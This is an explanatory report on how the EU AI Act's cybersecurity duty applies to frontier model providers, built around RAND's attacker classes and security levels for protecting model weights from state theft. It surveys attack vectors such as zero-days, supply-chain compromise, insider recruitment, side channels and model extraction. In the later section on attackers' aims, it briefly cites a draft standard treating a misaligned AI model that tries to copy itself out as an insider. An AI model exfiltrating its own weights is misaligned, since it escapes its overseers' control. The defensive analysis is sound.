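# State-level attackers (SL4 and SL5) in the threat models of general-purpose AI providers under the EU AI Act

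## What does the AI Act require, and what are security levels?

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter concerns general-purpose AI models, the large models that can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, and that other companies build products on. Companies that develop the most capable of these models have additional duties, including cybersecurity.

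The Act states that duty in a single line, which requires an "adequate" level of protection but doesn't specify against which attackers. This is a gap because the cost and nature of the work depend on the attacker. Measures that keep out an opportunistic criminal may not hinder a foreign intelligence service at all.

### Model weights

The most valuable thing to protect is usually the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A large model has billions of them. Learning them takes an enormous amount of computation, but the trained weights are stored in files, and anyone who can read those files can copy them. Someone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without asking the company that made it.

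Normally nobody outside the company needs a copy of the weights. The provider (the company that develops the model and puts it on the market) keeps them on servers it controls and sells access to the model. A customer sends a request, the model runs on the provider's servers, and the customer receives the answer. Because every request passes through those servers, the provider can screen it, record it, and close the account of a customer who asks for help with a weapon.

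Someone who steals a model's weights escapes most of the provider's safety measures. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), the EU's voluntary rulebook for providers, lists examples of such measures, including monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs, restricting access to vetted users, and training the model to refuse certain requests. The provider runs the filters, monitoring and access rules outside the model, so a thief doesn't get them with the weights. Refusals are trained into the weights themselves, but a thief can remove the refusals with a little more training. The Code mentions such "fine-tuning attacks" as a kind of pressure that safety measures should be able to withstand. The provider also can't recall a stolen copy or correct a fault it discovers later.

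Some providers publish their models' weights, which makes stealing them pointless. The Code's security commitment therefore applies in the months before release but ends once the weights are publicly available for download.

### Which models, and whose

The cybersecurity duty covers only general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most powerful models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of its "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

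*Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, sets out two ways a model can enter this category. The model may have "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Alternatively, the Commission may decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. Since capabilities are hard to measure, the Act adds a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic).

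A provider can challenge the presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the threshold or the provider knows that it will. The provider may argue in the same notification that the model is less capable than its training suggests, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. The threshold measures how much computation went into a model, and does not depend on how well the company guards the model or whether anybody has tried to steal it.

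According to the European Commission, a provider is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Offering access over the internet counts as placing it on the market. The Commission confirms that the rules apply to providers wherever they have their headquarters, and in practice they reach American companies. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that when a Commission spokesman discussed enforcement in September 2026, the Commission said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. Releasing a model under a free and open-source licence lifts some of the ordinary documentation duties, but not the additional duties for systemic risk. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, where the adaptation uses more than a third of the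 original training computation.

### The duty word by word

Under Article 55(1), providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and provide cybersecurity. Point (d) sets out the cybersecurity duty, which is to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model "and the physical infrastructure of the model" (*Article 55*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

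The provider must "ensure" an adequate level of protection, which demands more than trying to protect the model but less than guaranteeing that no attack succeeds. The duty covers the model, which is more than its weights, and the physical infrastructure, which must at least include the servers that hold and run it. The wording contains no geographical limit, so a data centre is not exempt merely because it is in Texas. *Recital 114*, on the European Commission's website, adds that protection is required whether the provider offers the model by itself or embeds it in a system or product.

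*Recital 115*, also on the European Commission's website, gives more detail. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they do not create duties, and this one is worded throughout in terms of what providers "should" do and what "could" help. Protection should "duly consider" the dangers the recital lists: "accidental model leakage, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures", cyberattacks, unauthorised access and model theft.

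The recital lists events without specifying who might cause them. Accidental leakage needs no attacker, and a user can circumvent safety measures without breaking into anything. "Model theft" covers theft by a dismissed employee with a portable drive or by a military hacking unit. The recital therefore does not show that states fall outside the duty, or that the duty requires defences that would stop them.

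The recital then lists what a provider might secure (weights, algorithms, servers and data sets) and how, from security policies to physical and digital access controls. Two qualifiers limit this list in different ways.

- Protection should extend along the whole life of the model "if appropriate". The natural reading is that this concerns time. Weights exist as files during training, well before any customer uses the model, and the recital leaves some room to argue about how early protection must start. The Code gives up that room: its Signatories, the providers that have signed it, commit themselves to protection along the entire lifecycle.
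- The measures should be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". This concerns strength. It ties protection to what could go wrong, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon needs more of it than a model that could not. "Circumstances" is vaguer. It could plausibly include a company's size and resources, and just as plausibly the fact that a foreign government has taken an interest in the company.

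"Adequate" is thus a relative term, and the Act only partly specifies what security must be adequate for. The Commission's FAQ states the purpose as preventing "theft, misuse or widespread consequences of malfunction", but does not set a required level of security. This approach is sensible because a fixed list of technical measures would soon have become outdated, but it means that a provider cannot determine from the Act how much security is enough.

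### The Code of Practice

The Code exists largely to fill such gaps. Independent experts chaired its drafting, which finished in July 2025. The Code's Safety and Security chapter turns the duties of Article 55 into commitments and measures. Signing is voluntary. Providers may instead show compliance by other appropriate methods, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

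Under Article 55(2), providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with one receives a presumption of conformity, which means it is presumed to obey the law so far as the standard covers the duty in question. Adherence to the Code brings no such presumption and, according to the Code's statement of objectives, is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A provider that neither adheres to a code nor complies with a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

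So the duty is the same for all providers, and the Code changes only how they prove compliance. A Signatory could in principle carry out every measure and still fall short of Article 55(1)(d), and a company could comply without signing. I doubt the first possibility matters much in practice, since one stated purpose of the Code is to let the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, assess the compliance of those who rely on the Code.

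### Dates, and the 2026 amendment

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission could not enforce them, and the AI Office promised to treat Signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet implemented everything. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

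*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement was due to start. It is best known for postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it does not change Articles 51 and 55 or the dates for general-purpose models. The law firm Steptoe also concludes, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, that the amendment does not "suspend or defer" the obligations on general-purpose models.

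One change does bear on the Code. Previously the Commission could approve a code by a formal legal act. The amended Article 56(6) drops that power, and the Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The stated reason is that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, which settles a point that the Code's authors had already conceded. (Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code, a leftover from the earlier procedure.)

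The AI Office has started to use its powers, sending its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Threat models

A provider needs a threat model to judge whether its security is adequate. A threat model is a structured account of what needs protecting, who might attack it, how, and with what consequences.

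Suppose a company stores the weights of its newest model in a data centre. A criminal gang that wants to sell copies emails the staff a link to a false login page to steal a password. An intelligence service that wants to use the model for its own hacking can send the same email, but it can also bribe or threaten an engineer who already has access. Email filters and a second login factor, both among the Code's security measures, will stop many of the gang's attempts, but they won't stop an engineer who logs in correctly. To guard against this, the company has to reduce the number of people who can access the weights and set alarms for unauthorised copying, which will get in the way of some legitimate work.

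If the company had left the intelligence service out of its threat model, the second set of measures might have looked like a waste of money. A company decides early which attackers to include, and most of its security spending follows from that decision.

### Security levels

People most often describe that choice using a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The report contains two scales, which people regularly confuse.

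RAND grades attacks in five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, ranked by the people, time, money, infrastructure and access behind an operation. OC4 covers the standard operations of the world's leading cyber-capable institutions, and OC5 covers their top-priority operations. The same state can conduct both, depending on the resources it is willing to commit to one target.

The other scale, security levels SL1 to SL5, grades defences. Each level is defined by the attack class with the same number. A system at SL4 can likely thwart most OC4 operations, but some may still succeed.

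Strictly speaking, SL4 describes a system, so "SL4 adversary" is shorthand for an attacker capable of OC4 operations, the kind that an SL4 system should usually stop. The shorthand is harmless as long as nobody infers a company's security level from it. A company that includes "SL4 attackers" in its threat model is worried about such attackers, but its defences may still be at SL2.

Neither scale appears in the Act, but the Code (Samwald et al.) cites the RAND report as an example of guidance. Signatories have to tell the AI Office how far their security measures align with such standards or guidance. This duty does not oblige a provider to reach any particular level.

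Applying RAND's scale to Article 55 therefore raises three questions. The first is which attackers belong in a provider's threat model, and whether they include the leading states. The answer depends in part on the second question, which is when an attack by a state is reasonably foreseeable rather than merely conceivable. The third is whether protection can be legally "adequate" if it would probably fail to stop a state attack that the provider has foreseen and documented.

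## What can attackers at each level do?

Whether a leading state belongs in a provider's threat model depends partly on what it could do that a criminal gang could not. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the source of the OC and SL scales, lists ways to steal a model's weights and estimates how likely each is to work for each class of attacker.

### How RAND built the scale

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts: 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), six people who worked on information security for governments, six prominent members of the security industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. People in government have most of the first-hand knowledge of state operations, so six interviewees from that group are a weak basis for judging what intelligence services can do, although some of the others may have served in government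 earlier.

The researchers used these interviews and published sources to compile 38 attack vectors, which are distinct routes by which an attacker gets closer to the weights. They sorted the vectors into nine categories. Four cover ordinary digital intrusion: running unauthorised code, abusing existing passwords and keys, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, access to hard-to-reach networks and data, physical access, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion.

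RAND listed most attack vectors because it found evidence that somebody had used them successfully. It also included a vector if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them said it had been used in real cases that remain secret. This last rule let RAND include some advanced methods that only a few states use and that the list would otherwise have missed.

The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker. RAND showed them draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could debate. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. The published numbers are a rounded "center of mass" of opinion, so nobody could recompute them from the experts' answers. RAND overrode experts only where the evidence contradicted them, for instance if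 someone called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

### The five classes of operation

The table gives RAND's figures for each class.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure | Prior access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal | None |
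| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major, built for cyberattacks | None for outsiders, significant for insiders |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast, plus state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Not specified |
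| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, plus the same state resources | Developed over decades |

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up on protecting the know-how behind AI models, reprints these definitions unchanged.

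RAND gives the titles only as examples and states that the definition overrides them. A criminal group with a hundred specialists and a government's protection would belong in OC4, but an intelligence service is not running an OC4 operation when it assigns a few people to a minor target for a month. Attackers in the higher classes also do more than hack, and RAND's definition of OC4 includes specialists in human intelligence and physical operations.

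In *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo describes the top two classes more informally. OC4 operations are the best that most countries can manage, but a few countries run them routinely and value quantity over quality. Nevo compares these routine operations to a country's army and OC5 operations to its special forces.

RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Public evidence is sparse, but the figure is plausible. According to press reports cited by RAND and based on leaked documents, American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, though it is unknown how many would have counted as OC4.

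The figures are rough ceilings on a continuum, with wide gaps between them. An operation with 300 people and $100 million exceeds the OC4 definition, so it falls into OC5. Yet RAND describes OC5 in terms of the "handful of operations" that the most capable states prioritise most, and a state could presumably afford many $100 million operations that aren't among its top priorities. A provider that dismisses OC5 because it can't imagine being worth a billion dollars to anyone may therefore overlook these smaller operations.

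### What a feasibility score means

RAND scores each attack vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent. RAND treats a vector as feasible for a class if it scores above 1, so an "infeasible" attack may still have up to a 20 per cent chance of success.

Each score is for one operation against one arbitrary target. RAND assumes the target is an average technology company with readily available security measures, roughly SL1. If the attack defeats a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes the company has that defence. The score combines whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would go ahead given the costs and risks. Where a class contains very different actors, RAND scores the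 one best able to carry out the attack.

An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker reach the weights, even if more steps remain. The score of 5 for social engineering (tricking people into giving access) at OC3 therefore does not mean that a criminal gang has an 80 per cent chance of stealing a model. If a theft needs three independent steps and each works 80 per cent of the time, it succeeds only about half the time.

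RAND notes that an attacker's chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. Ten independent attempts with a 20 per cent chance each would produce at least one success 89 per cent of the time. Real attempts are less independent, because a defender who notices the first will look for the second, and a single strong defence may defeat all ten. Even so, a low score is less reassuring when the attacker can keep trying.

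Because of the SL1 assumption, a frontier developer can't take its own probabilities from RAND's table. A company with much better security than average should face lower probabilities throughout. The scores are more useful for comparing attackers.

### From crime syndicates to routine state operations

One way to compare the classes is to count the vectors that score 4 or 5, which means they work more than 60 per cent of the time. Amateurs have none, OC2 attackers have two, crime syndicates (OC3) have 13, routine state operations (OC4) have 18 and OC5 attackers have 29. Well-organised gangs are already dangerous to an ordinary company, and by this count the step from OC3 to OC4 is smaller than the steps on either side of it.

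The bigger change at OC4 is that more attacks become possible. Of the nine vectors that score 1 for OC3, only one still does for OC4.

An OC4 attacker's advantage over an OC3 attacker comes mainly from what the state already owns before the operation begins, rather than from the larger budget. The OC4 budget is ten times the OC3 budget, but it must support ten times as many people for longer. It comes to $100,000 per person for the year, which in many countries would barely cover salaries.

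A state-level attacker's most important asset may be its stock of zero-days, software flaws that the vendor and the defenders do not yet know of or have not yet fixed. Crime syndicates (OC3) can find or buy some. RAND gives OC3 a score of 4 for exploiting individual zero-days, and reports market prices between $10,000 and $2.5 million. OC3 scores only 2 for access to zero-days at scale, while OC4 scores 4 and OC5 scores 5.

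The number of zero-days an attacker has matters because companies protect valuable systems with several layers of defence. An attacker with two may get through two layers and be stopped by a third, while one with fifty can expect to have a zero-day for many of the products in the way, including the monitoring software meant to detect the attack. RAND therefore scores individual zero-days and zero-days at scale as separate attack vectors.

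States can also obtain such flaws in ways that private groups can't. China requires researchers to report newly discovered flaws to the government before telling the company whose product is affected. According to Nevo, the government passes them on to its hacking units. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use. Nevo also told Rodriguez and Harris that a capable attacker can break into the channels through which researchers report flaws, and so get a steady supply of them.

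Once a state has such a tool, using it again costs little. RAND argues that states develop and maintain their tools anyway and use them many times, so analysts misjudge states when they estimate a system's strength by the price of breaking into it, as they often do. They might, for example, dismiss an attack because it needs a $500,000 exploit and the prize seems worth less. Every use risks exposing the flaw and losing it for later operations, but the expected loss can be far below the purchase price.

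Breaking into one supplier can similarly give attackers a choice of thousands of targets. The SolarWinds operation began in 2019, and investigators attributed it to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers corrupted the updates of a widely used network management program, and about 18,000 organisations installed the corrupted software. The attackers then chose more than 200 of these organisations for closer attention, controlled each intrusion by hand, and went undetected for about 14 months.

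Non-state attackers can also carry out supply-chain attacks. RAND scores OC3 at 4 and OC4 at 5, both for attacks through the services and equipment a company uses and for attacks through outside code in its software. The gap is wider for attacks that rely on infrastructure that states control or can reach but gangs usually cannot. For eavesdropping and wiretaps, OC3 scores 2 and OC4 scores 4.

### The attacks that only states can mount

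The following vectors all score 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3.

| Vector | What it involves | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional backdoors | Weaknesses planted in the products or protocols that control access | 2 | 2 |
| Model extraction | Working out the weights by querying the model | 2 | 3 |
| Side-channel attacks | Inferring secrets from physical traces such as power use, timing or sound | 2 | 3 |
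| Evasion of physical access control | Getting past the systems that keep people out of a site | 3 | 5 |
| Penetration of hardware security | Defeating protections built into a device | 2 | 3 |
| Armed break-in | Taking the weights by force | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | Seizing the site with armed forces | 1 | 2 |
| Candidate placement | Getting an agent hired by the company | 3 | 5 |
| Organisational leverage | Exploiting influence over the company itself | 3 | 5 |

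RAND writes of eight such vectors, but its table contains nine. It may have left out military takeover, the only one that remains infeasible at OC4. Elsewhere RAND says that "about a dozen" vectors are probably infeasible for non-state actors, which doesn't match the table either. The scores are approximate, and these discrepancies make little practical difference.

Most of these attacks need a person or a device in a particular place. A security team that thinks of foreign intelligence as a very good hacking group will prepare for more and better software exploits, but may leave recruitment, building security and investors to other departments.

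### What top-priority operations add

RAND scores six attack vectors two points higher for OC5 than for OC4: armed break-ins, evading physical access controls, placing a candidate in the company, exploiting organisational leverage, exploiting access the company has approved, and reaching air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. Only the last is chiefly a technical problem. RAND gives OC3 and OC4 a 2 for air-gapped networks, and OC5 a 4. Disconnecting a system from the internet is therefore a fairly strong defence against routine state operations, but a much weaker one against a state's best effort.

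Few of these gains come from ordinary hacking, partly because of how RAND designed the scores. Against an average company, OC4 attackers already score 5 on nine vectors, including individual zero-days and social engineering, so OC5 attackers can't score higher on them. The difference could be large against a well-defended company, but the table doesn't show it because the scores are based on SL1 targets.

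The definition of OC5 also includes expertise "years ahead of the (public) state of the art". The best-documented example is differential cryptanalysis, a method that breaks many ciphers. Academic researchers published it in the late 1980s. IBM later disclosed that it had discovered the method by 1974, and that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, already knew of it. Designers who did not know of the method could hardly have protected their ciphers against it, except by luck.

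That case is half a century old, and academic cryptography has grown greatly since. It is hard to establish whether intelligence services still have such a long lead, because they would keep it secret. More recent evidence concerns individual flaws. An earlier RAND study, from 2017, found that a median of five years passed between when an exploit developer discovered a zero-day and when an outside party detected it. Chinese hackers also acquired an American exploit and used it at least four years before it was publicly discovered. Attackers can therefore keep particular tools secret for years, which is less than a lead in whole methods but enough to defeat a defender who relies on fixes for known flaws.

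RAND does not assume that attackers with such knowledge can succeed at every attack. It gives both OC4 and OC5 a score of 3 for breaking the encryption or authentication of an access control system. Even OC5 scores below 4 on nine of the 38 vectors.

### How far to trust the scale

In RAND's scale, people, money, time, infrastructure and access all increase from one class to the next, and each class includes the abilities of those below it. Real attackers do not always fit this pattern. A small country might have excellent informers inside a company but mediocre hackers. A rich company engaged in industrial espionage might spend $10 million but have no power to intercept communications or protect its staff from arrest. RAND acknowledges the simplification and advises readers to find the class that "best fits" and adjust from there.

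The OC3 grouping is more problematic because it combines an employee with legitimate access and a gang of ten professional hackers, who RAND concedes have little in common. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same and the necessary defences partly overlap. Nevo explained the grouping to Rodriguez and Harris by saying that both may already be past the first line of defence, the insider because of their job and the gang because it has zero-days.

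This reasoning makes sense for planning a security budget, but it obscures which attacker a score describes. RAND scores the most capable actor in each class, so an OC3 score may reflect the insider on one vector and the gang on another. A company could be well protected against gangs while hundreds of its employees can copy the weights. Nevo calculated that if 50 employees can read the weights and the company is 98 per cent sure that each is trustworthy, the chance that all 50 are trustworthy is only about 36 per cent, assuming that their decisions are independent. States can exploit the same weakness, because an OC4 operation may begin by recruiting one of these employees.

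RAND also mostly assumes that the state is a foreign government trying to copy the weights in secret. It says a company would have a "significantly harder time" if its own government conducted cyber or physical operations on domestic soil. This assumption will suit some providers under the Act better than others. The secrecy is also hard to reconcile with RAND's inclusion of military takeover. Taken literally, a score of 2 means that a top-priority operation has at least a 20 per cent chance of seizing an arbitrary technology company by military force. This is hard to believe for a company in California, but more plausible for one near a hostile border.

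Expert disagreement is a more serious problem for SL4 and SL5 attackers. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about OC1 to OC3 but much less about OC4 and OC5. They agreed more about ordinary digital intrusion than about physical access, suppliers and human intelligence, which account for much of the difference between gangs and states. They disagreed most about side-channel attacks and access to zero-days at scale. They agreed mainly that nobody knew what attackers could do with attacks specific to AI.

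Some experts told Nevo's team that standard industry practice protects a company even against the most capable states, while others said that nothing physically possible would stop those states. Nevo rejects the first view because well-defended organisations are known to have been breached, and the second because states have failed to get secrets they wanted. That leaves a wide range of views in between, which a single score conceals. A 3 could mean that every expert expected even odds, or that half thought the attack easy and half thought it hopeless.

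The disagreement arises because security firms see few of the most capable operations, and only those that somebody caught. By contrast, they see tens of thousands of amateur and opportunistic attacks every year, and can check their beliefs against them. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND concludes that its scores may well underestimate the threat. This is a reasonable inference about how often states attack, but it does not establish how often they succeed against good defences, since failed operations can stay secret too.

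The scores also depend on what the attacker is trying to obtain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same five classes to algorithmic insights, the techniques that make models better or cheaper, and identified 44 vectors. Their 20 experts considered several feasible even for OC1, including social engineering and leaks through former employees. An engineer can reveal an idea in conversation, whereas the weights of a large model fill terabytes. An organisation that can protect its weights from amateurs may therefore still lose algorithmic insights to them.

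A state might also attempt more than theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from a non-profit task force, uses RAND's OC5 figures to describe the attacker but widens the list of aims. It covers sabotage and corrupted training data as well as stolen weights, and counts a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider. RAND's 38 vectors leave out attacks on a model's integrity, such as poisoning its training data. The Act's cybersecurity duty extends beyond theft, so a provider that relied on RAND's list alone would have an incomplete threat model.

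The scores date from 2024. RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and all five attacks specific to AI. The class definitions may also become outdated, because they measure strength in people and dollars, and AI tools can change how much a given number of people achieve.

### The other "SL 4"

Engineers in other fields may take "SL4" to mean something else. IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for securing industrial control systems, the computers that run facilities such as factories and power stations. It also defines security levels 1 to 4 by the attacker.

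Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard*, a manufacturer's guide, summarises the standard's security levels (SLs) by attackers' skills, motivation, means and resources. SL 1 protects against mistakes and casual violations, SL 2 against hackers and cybercriminals with simple means, and SL 3 against sophisticated attacks by groups with moderate resources. SL 4 protects against highly motivated nation states with multidisciplinary teams.

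The top level of the industrial scale, SL 4, covers all states as a single group. RAND divides state operations into OC4 and OC5, and OC5 has ten times the people and a hundred times the money. Industrial SL 4 therefore does not match either RAND level neatly. The industrial definitions also use words such as "moderate" and "extended", which are open to interpretation, where RAND gives numbers. Schneider Electric puts cybercrime at SL 2, while OT Security Notes (2026), a set of teaching notes, puts organised crime at SL 3. RAND's numbers are crude, but they make two readers less likely to place the same gang in different classes.

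The IEC 62443 and RAND levels also apply to different things. Under IEC 62443, an operator divides a plant into zones by risk and, as IEC explains, assigns each zone a target level. The standard separately grades the capabilities of the control systems that might go into a zone. A component capable of IEC SL 4 could be used in a data centre that protects model weights far less well than RAND's SL4 requires. A provider that reports a security level to the AI Office should name the scale.

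PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* objects that the industrial scale bases its levels on the attacker's skills and resources, which makes it difficult to compare a cyberattack with the other risks a company must pay to prevent. The same objection applies to RAND's scale. PERA reports that many companies instead base levels on how bad the consequences of a breach would be. For a provider under the AI Act, those consequences depend on what the stolen model can do, which RAND's classes don't measure. A weak model and a dangerous one may face the same OC4 attacker, with very different results if the attack succeeds.

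## What does it take to stop SL4 and SL5 attackers?

RAND sets a benchmark for each security level, which lists the minimum measures it thinks are needed to stop the matching class of attack. It based these lists partly on its table of attacks. As a rule, a measure first appears at the lowest level whose attackers have more than a 20 per cent chance of succeeding with the attack it counters. For example, investor vetting first appears at SL4 because RAND thinks only states can exploit influence over the company itself.

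Each benchmark includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND offers the benchmarks as guidance rather than as a standard. A company might reach a level by other means, or might implement every listed measure and still fall short.

### From SL3 to SL5

SL3 is the level for crime syndicates and malicious employees, so RAND already assumes that the attacker may have a staff account or a zero-day. The company keeps the weights on dedicated machines in a few central places. Even authorised staff normally can't read the weights directly. They use software that runs the model and returns results. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and the company maintains two independent layers of defence. Many common tools, including popular software for debugging models and studying their internals, need full access to the weights, so they don't meet the SL3 benchmark.

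The table compares some of RAND's requirements at the top three levels.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |
| Where the weights are | A few central locations, on dedicated machines | Physically separate setups with a few defined connections | A completely isolated network, or tamper-proof modules |
| Outbound data | One option is a software limit of about 1% of the weights' size per year | A hardware limit on all connections, about 5% per year | At most 50 GB per month from the isolated network, by any route |
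| Security staff | 24 people or 5% of the company, whichever is more | About 100 people | Also a dedicated team searching for zero-days |
| Experience with state-level attackers | At least one person | At least ten people | As SL4 |
| Suppliers | Reviewed and reputable | Audited hardware, approved applications only | In-house or extremely reliable sources only |
| Guarding | Locked or guarded at all times | Nobody can enter alone or in a pair without further approval | Several armed guards, and nobody works alone |

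At SL4, the company can no longer trust ordinary computers, because an attacker with dozens of zero-days can probably take over any of them, including the ones that enforce the company's security rules. At the most critical points, RAND's SL4 measures therefore build the restrictions into specialised hardware instead of relying on software and general-purpose hardware.

The weights sit in a protected setup, which may be a single device or a whole data centre. Every connection to the outside runs through simple chips that can't run arbitrary code and only pass on requests to use or train the model. Staff leave phones and laptops outside. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't offer such a setup, though a more customised service might. If so, a provider that rents its computing power would need the cloud company's cooperation to reach SL4.

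### Confidential computing

Companies routinely encrypt files on a disk and data sent over a network. Weights are more exposed while the model is running, because an ordinary server decrypts them into its memory, where anyone who controls the operating system can read them. Confidential computing protects them with a trusted execution environment, an area of a chip that the rest of the machine and its administrators can't read.

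The process has four steps:

1. The weights arrive at the server in encrypted form.
2. The chip measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets the provider check that the chip is genuine and runs only approved code.
3. The approved code decrypts the weights inside the protected area. RAND wants the protected area to generate the decryption key itself and never release it.
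4. The code runs the model and sends out only the answer.

The weights thus stay encrypted everywhere except inside the protected area. Irregular, an AI security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, explains that the model runs there on unencrypted weights that cannot be seen from outside.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step for protecting weights, but in 2024 RAND considered the version for AI chips not yet ready for production. That version has since become a commercial product. The chip maker NVIDIA publishes a reference design in which a model runs on a customer's premises while the provider keeps exclusive control of the weights.

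The commercial product still doesn't fully meet RAND's SL4 requirements. RAND requires protection against physical attacks on the chip, but Thiergart and colleagues note in their 2026 draft standard that commercial threat models exclude such attacks. They also note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so the AI chip can't protect the weights by itself.

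Approved code leaves another gap, because an attacker who controls the server might call individually harmless operations in an order that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the chip could check the sequence, or that developers could merge the operations into larger blocks and verify those. They list the feasibility of both for real workloads as an open question.

### How long would a theft take?

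The weights of a large model fill terabytes, while an answer to a customer usually fills a few kilobytes. A company can exploit this difference by limiting how fast data leaves the protected setup. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, such as a low-bandwidth cable. Even an attacker who controls every computer in the setup can't send data out faster than the cable allows.

If the weights take up 1 terabyte and the company adopts RAND's example limit of 5 per cent of their size per year, the limit allows 50 gigabytes a year, or about 137 megabytes a day. At that rate, a full copy would take 20 years.

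The thief may not need a full copy. Models that store each weight in 16 bits often still perform decently with 4 bits per weight, so the thief could take a 4-bit copy of 250 gigabytes in 1,825 days. RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities, because many models consist of partly separate components. Stealing a quarter of the 4-bit copy would take about 456 days. RAND therefore advises companies to set the limit as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are, which in this example means 5 gigabytes a year.

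Such limits are workable in a research laboratory but hard to apply to a popular product. At about six bytes per English word, 137 megabytes is 23 million words, so a service with ten million daily users could give each of them about two words a day. The company could add more protected setups, each with its own limit, but an attacker who had broken into several could copy a different part of the model from each.

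This may explain why RAND's experts heatedly debated output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal use, while others thought they were ineffective and severely harmful to normal use. RAND says more research is needed to set the threshold.

### Layers, and people who know intelligence agencies

RAND counts a layer of defence as independent only if it should hold even after all the others have failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, the company must treat the whole system as having failed.

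More layers help because the attacker has to defeat all of them. If an attacker has even odds against each layer, two layers give a 25 per cent chance of getting through, four give about 6 per cent and eight give 0.4 per cent. These figures assume that the layers fail independently. An administrator who can switch off three layers, or a flawed chip that every layer relies on, gives the attacker much better odds.

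States also attack through people, so at SL4, staff with direct access to the weights go through a programme comparable to the one the United States uses for people who handle nuclear weapons. Changes to the code that protects the weights take effect only after at least 24 hours. Otherwise an attacker who had taken over several employees' computers could propose and approve a malicious change overnight.

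The company also needs people who have dealt with intelligence services. RAND calls for at least ten members of the security team to have hands-on experience of both attack and defence in state-level operations, and for outside testers to have a record of dealing with capable foreign services. A team that has only dealt with criminals might test the login page thoroughly but overlook the possibility that a new colleague works for a foreign state.

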